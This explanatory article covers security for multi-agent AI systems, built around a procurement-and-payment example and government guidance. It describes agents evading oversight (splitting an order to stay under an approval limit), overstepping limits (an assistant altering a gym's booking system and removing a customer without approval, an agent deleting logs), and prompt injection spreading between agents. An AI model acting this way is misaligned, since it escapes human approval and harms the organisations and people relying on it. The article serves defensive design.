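A developer can replace a stolen SSH key, but she cannot take back a leaked customer list, because the recipient can keep a copy. Private data therefore has to be protected mainly by limits on what the agent can read and which outgoing connections it can make. The remaining approvals should be reserved for actions whose effects nobody can undo or limit, such as sending a confidential file to a new recipient or signing a contract.

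## A procurement agent and government guidance for systems of several agents

An approval step for payments works only if the agent that requests a payment cannot also approve it. This is easy to arrange with one agent and one user, but harder when agents pass work to one another, because an agent may take instructions from a second agent and send its results to a third without a person watching.

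On May 1, 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) describes an organization whose agent approves purchases and corresponds with vendors on its own. For convenience, the organization gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all the agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because they record these actions as the work of a trusted agent.

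The agencies made up this case, and the guidance reports no tests of the recommended controls.

### From a request to a payment

Suppose a manufacturer divides the same work among four agents, and a mechanic needs a new pump.

| Step | Data passed on | Authority used | What a compromised agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintenance agent requests a pump | Part number and price limit | The mechanic's right to request purchases | Request something nobody needs |
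| The vendor agent collects quotes | Text written by outside vendors | Access to the vendor mailbox | Pass on a false price or an injection |
| The procurement agent approves an order | Vendor and amount | The right to commit money | Approve an inflated order |
| The payment agent pays the invoice | Approval and bank details | The right to send money | Pay the wrong account |

Data and authority come from different places. The vendor's text moves down the table from agent to agent, and by the third step it looks like a message from a colleague. The company, not the vendor or the mechanic, gave the procurement agent its authority to spend in advance, so anyone who can influence that agent can use that authority.

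In the agencies' example, one agent handles both contracts and approvals. An attacker who controls it can raise the price in the contract and then approve an invoice for the higher price. If the accounting department later compares the two documents, they will match.

The attacker in that example changes contracts but not the audit logs. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies warn that compromised agents could alter logs too. They also describe an agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because it has broad write access, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. A procurement agent with similar access could erase the record of the original contract price, which may be the only evidence that the price changed.

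### Five groups of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list the procurement case under privilege risks. These include stolen identities and permissions that were too broad from the start, such as a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings. If the procurement and payment agents share one long-lived key, a thief who copies it can act as either, and the bank connection cannot distinguish one agent's requests from the other's.

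**Design and configuration** risks come from decisions made during setup. Suppose the software checks in January whether the agent may sign large contracts, and saves the answer. If the manufacturer withdraws that right in June, the agent can still sign. In the agencies' example of a customer-support agent, an attacker uses saved permission checks like this one to reach account functions. Because the system is poorly segmented, the attacker then moves on to neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds.

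**Behavior** risks can arise without an attacker. An agent told to avoid delays might split a $12,000 order in two to stay under a $10,000 limit for human approval. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites a real case that ABC News reported in August. An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it could not reverse the removal.

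Structural risks come from the connections between agents. If the quote service fails, the vendor agent may invent a plausible price, and the procurement agent may accept it as true. A small fault in the orchestrator can also make agents hand the same task back and forth until the system runs out of capacity. Outside tools add further risks because an attacker can publish one under a name similar to a genuine tool's, and agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

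**Accountability** risks appear when someone tries to find out what went wrong. If the company overpays for the pump, the cause may lie in the request, the quote, the approval or the payment. Each agent saw only part of the task and has a separate log. Running the same request again may not reproduce the mistake, because a model can act differently on identical prompts.

The groups overlap so much that they are more useful as a checklist than as a classification. The procurement case involves excessive privileges, a permission review that happened only once, agents that trusted each other without checking, and misleading logs. It clearly illustrates every group except behavior. A company that fixed only the privileges would limit the theft but might still take months to notice it.

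### An identity for each agent

The agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys or certificates. Some agents can create sub-agents, which may run under the parent's identity unless they are given their own. The company keeps a registry of approved agents, denies access to any agent or key not listed there, and regularly compares the registry with the agents that are running.

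For calls between agents, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides prove their identity with certificates. The payment agent can then reject messages from an impostor. The stated purpose is "non-repudiation," meaning that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. TLS does not provide this, because it authenticates the connection but leaves no signature on each message for an auditor to verify later. A separate recommendation, to sign authorized commands cryptographically, suits that purpose better.

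Neither measure detects a genuine agent that is following an attacker's instructions. If a vendor's email contains an injection and the vendor agent passes it on, the message still has a valid signature. The agencies also suggest making agents prove that they are running unmodified code. That would expose a replaced program but not an injection, which leaves the code unchanged.

### Authority that shrinks at each delegation

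The agencies would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and from delegating without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. They also recommend narrowing privileges for each sub-task and revoking elevated ones as soon as the sub-task is finished. Together these measures suggest a simple rule. If *A*₀ is the set of actions that the first person in the chain may take, and *S*₁ to *Sₙ* are the limits added at each delegation, the last agent may take only the actions in:

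*A*ₙ = *A*₀ ∩ *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₙ

Suppose the plant manager may spend up to $20,000 with any of 40 approved vendors. She authorizes the procurement agent to buy one pump for at most $8,000 from any of three vendors by Friday. The procurement agent authorizes the vendor agent only to request quotes from those three. A prompt injection in a quote could make the vendor agent misreport a price, but couldn't make it pay anyone, because the procurement agent never gave it permission to make payments.

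The rule causes a problem when the request comes from the mechanic, who may ask for a pump but may not spend money. If the software limits every agent to the mechanic's rights, none of them can buy the pump. If the procurement agent uses its own rights instead, a well-worded request from anyone could lead to a payment, which makes the agent a confused deputy. The mechanic's request can therefore start the process, but the payment system needs separate proof that someone entitled to spend the money approved this vendor and this amount.

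Short-lived delegations also interrupt legitimate work. If the vendors take until Monday to reply, the manager has to renew the delegation. This is a small burden for one pump order but a considerable one for a purchasing department with hundreds of open orders.

### Messages that software can check

Attackers can read, alter, replay or forge messages between agents. Replay is easy to overlook because the repeated message is genuine. If an attacker captures an instruction to pay $8,000 and sends it five times, a system that checks only the signature could pay $40,000. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking that each message is intact and fresh. The payment system can check freshness by giving each order a unique number, refusing to pay the same order twice and rejecting expired approvals.

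These checks don't make the contents safe. The guidance also recommends cleaning inputs, filtering for injections and setting a clear order of priority among instructions in the prompt, but the adaptive tests described earlier give little reason to rely on the filtering or the order of priority. For the pump, the vendor agent could instead return only a vendor number, a part number, a price and a delivery date, and ordinary software could reject anything else. This applies Brauchler's safe-type rule between agents. A false price could still get through, and the receiving agent would lose important details, such as a vendor's warning that the pump needs a different fitting. A person could read the vendor's comments separately.

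### Splitting duties, and whether a second agent helps

The agencies propose separate roles such as "Orchestrator," "Reader" and "Actuator." In the pump example, the agent that reads vendors' email cannot approve orders, and the one that approves orders cannot edit contracts or send money. An attacker who wants to raise a price and have it paid would then have to influence several agents.

For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents. High stakes call for a person's approval as well. Suppose each of three agents has a 10% chance of approving a forged invoice. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three approve it is:

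0.1³ = 0.001, or one in 1,000

But if all three run on the same model and read the same forged invoice, the chance that they all wrongly approve the order could stay close to one in ten. Requiring unanimous approval will also hold up about 14% of legitimate orders (1 − 0.95³) if each agent wrongly rejects 5% of them, independently of the others.

The reviewers are more useful if they check different evidence. One can compare the bank details with a database that the vendor cannot edit, and another can confirm that the warehouse received the pump. Neither check needs a language model, which is close to the Cloud Security Alliance's principle of keeping authorization outside the model. Using different evidence also avoids having three agents make the same mistake.

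The guidance requires the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. That rule is not enough, because an agent can split an order to stay under a limit. As with the shopping agent's card, the limit has to cover total spending over some period, and the accounting system has to calculate that total. People also approve too readily when they receive many requests, so the company should reserve human approval for large orders, new vendors and changed bank details.

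The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this rules out the procurement agent, because it approves payments. Yet many of their recommendations concern high-impact actions and privileged credentials, which a low-risk agent would rarely need, so the agencies probably expect organizations to use agents for riskier tasks than they advise. A company that follows the restriction could still save much of the clerical work by letting agents collect quotes and draft orders while an employee makes every commitment.

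### Logs that agents cannot edit

The agencies recommend running agents in isolated areas with no write access to logs. A person must review any request to delete a log. The agencies also recommend a unified record of all exchanges between agents, and several independent monitors that compare what agents report with what the system recorded.

Who writes each log entry matters as much as who can change it, because a procurement agent that describes its own actions can leave out the price change without editing the log. The contract system should record the old price, the new price and the identity that made the change, and the bank connection should record the payment. The log should also include the chain of delegation, so that an auditor can trace the payment back to the manager who authorized it.

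A developer can make later tampering visible by linking the entries. Let *eᵢ* be an entry and *H* a cryptographic hash, the kind of fingerprint used earlier to detect changed tool descriptions. The system stores with each entry:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *eᵢ*)

Changing an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it. The company has to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the log's operator cannot reach, because otherwise an attacker could recalculate the whole chain.

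None of this would have raised an alarm in the procurement case, where the log was accurate and the agent had permission for everything it did. A monitor would have needed to detect that contract prices were rising just before payments. Full logs are also large and repetitive, as the agencies acknowledge, and they gather private data in one place. A company could keep complete records of contract changes and payments for years and delete most of the agents' intermediate text much sooner.

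### How an injection could spread between agents

The agencies warn that one compromised agent can pass a malicious plan to its peers. A simple calculation helps to compare the controls. Suppose *k* other agents read each agent's messages, and each reader has probability *q* of following an injection and repeating it in its own messages. One compromised agent then compromises on average:

*R* = *k* × *q*

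With five readers and *q* = 0.3, *R* is 1.5, so the number of newly compromised agents grows by half in each round until few are left to compromise. If *q* falls to 0.1, *R* is 0.5, and the attack dies out after reaching about 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 agents on average, including the first.

Giving agents separate identities changes neither *k* nor *q*, because a compromised agent sends messages under its own valid identity. Limits on who may send messages to whom reduce *k*. A shared memory or message board raises *k*, because every agent that reads it counts. Fixed message fields reduce *q* by leaving little room for an instruction to copy itself. Narrow authority limits what each compromised agent can do but doesn't slow the spread.

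Measurements on single agents give only a rough idea of *q*. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, attackers could try each scenario hundreds of times. A message passed between agents may get only one attempt, and it has to make the next agent both obey and repeat it. Both differences suggest a lower *q*, at least for the strongest models. Attackers almost always succeeded against the open-weight models in those tests, so a company that uses cheaper models for minor agents may be making those agents the easiest way to attack the system.

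The evidence for fixed fields is better, because they stopped every attack in the scheduling experiment by Jacob and colleagues. That experiment measured the theft of calendar entries, so it supports restricting messages but does not show how far an injection would spread through a larger system.

The formula also treats every agent as equally exposed. In the pump example, the vendor agent constantly reads text from strangers, while the payment agent should never read any. Keeping free text away from the payment agent improves security more than the same reduction in *q* across all four agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe current evaluation methods as sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly realistic, so a company should test its own arrangement of agents before relying on any general figure.

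### Zero trust and the German-French principles

Zero trust is a security approach in which no user, device or program is trusted merely because it is inside the company's network. NKCS's *BSI Zero Trust position paper published*, a German government notice, traces the approach to the assumption that an attacker has already broken in and describes minimal rights for every entity as its core. Systems verify identity and permission continually instead of only when an entity first connects. The agents working with the procurement agent skipped such checks and accepted its output because it came from a familiar agent.

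Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI published a paper in August 2025 that applies this approach to language models. The date comes from ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications*. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) names the French data protection authority as co-author, apparently by mistake. *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, an entry in the AI policy collection of Colombia's Universidad de los Andes, lists the paper's six principles. The table applies each one to the pump purchase.

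| Principle | Boundary it mainly protects | Use in the pump purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorization | Retrieval, tool call, action and messages between agents | The payment system checks the sender and the approval for every payment |
| Input and output restrictions | Endpoint, tool call and messages between agents | The vendor agent returns only fixed fields |
| Sandboxing | Action | A compromised quote tool cannot reach the contract files |
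| Monitoring, reporting and control | All of them, mostly after the event | Someone can stop the agents when prices change unexpectedly |
| Threat intelligence | None directly | Staff learn about new attacks and adjust the other controls |
| Awareness | None directly, though it supports human approval | Buyers know why they should confirm new bank details by phone |

ANSSI's own summary, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), emphasizes limited access rights, transparent decisions and human supervision of critical decisions. The five-country guidance covers the same priorities in much more technical detail, down to the type of connection between agents. The German-French paper prescribes no particular technology, which should keep it useful for longer but leaves developers with more to work out.

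Continual verification would fix the outdated permission from January, but it would not stop an agent from misusing current permissions that are too broad, because every check would correctly approve the request. Minimal rights are therefore the more important half of zero trust in the procurement case. Privacy Daily also quotes the paper's warning that "residual risks may remain" even if a company follows all of the paper's principles.

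### The unfinished US control overlays

NIST is working on more detailed documents, called control overlays, for AI systems. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that an overlay adapts a standard selection of controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalog to a particular kind of system. The catalog contains security controls such as least privilege and event logging. An organization that already uses it could add the controls for agents without designing a new security program.

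The web page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* project lists five planned use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and security for AI developers. Separating single-agent from multi-agent systems is sensible, since only multi-agent systems face delegation between agents and attacks that spread from one agent to another. NIST plans to publish the overlays for both in one volume, IR 8605D.

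NIST plans to release that volume last. In a January outline, NIST (2026) aimed to publish drafts of the general overview and the predictive AI overlay by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, and to finish all the volumes in 2027 if resources allowed. The project page, as updated on October 20, still had only the January outline for predictive AI, so the schedule has probably slipped.

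The outline is of limited use for the pump purchase because neither of its two examples, a system that predicts equipment failures and one that screens job applicants, has agents that delegate to one another. It does show how detailed the agent overlay may be. For each control, NIST plans to explain at which stage of a system's life it applies, how to adapt it and which known attack it addresses. The entry on least privilege already limits models and data pipelines, as well as people, to the minimum access they need.

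### Which of these documents are binding

None of these documents requires a company to do anything. CISA describes the joint guidance as a set of recommendations, and the guidance ends with a disclaimer that it is general material and not legal advice. Universidad de los Andes classifies the German-French principles as not mandatory. NIST has not yet published a full draft of the predictive AI overlay, which it says organizations would adapt and apply as needed.

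The only binding instruction on NIST's project page comes from an executive order of September 29, 2026, which requires US executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence." The project's name therefore changed from COSAiS to COSIS in October.

A contract can make any of these recommendations binding on a supplier. The manufacturer could require the procurement agent's supplier to provide separate identities, expiring delegations and logs that the agents cannot change. The contract should name these features, because a promise to "follow" guidance this broad would be hard to enforce.
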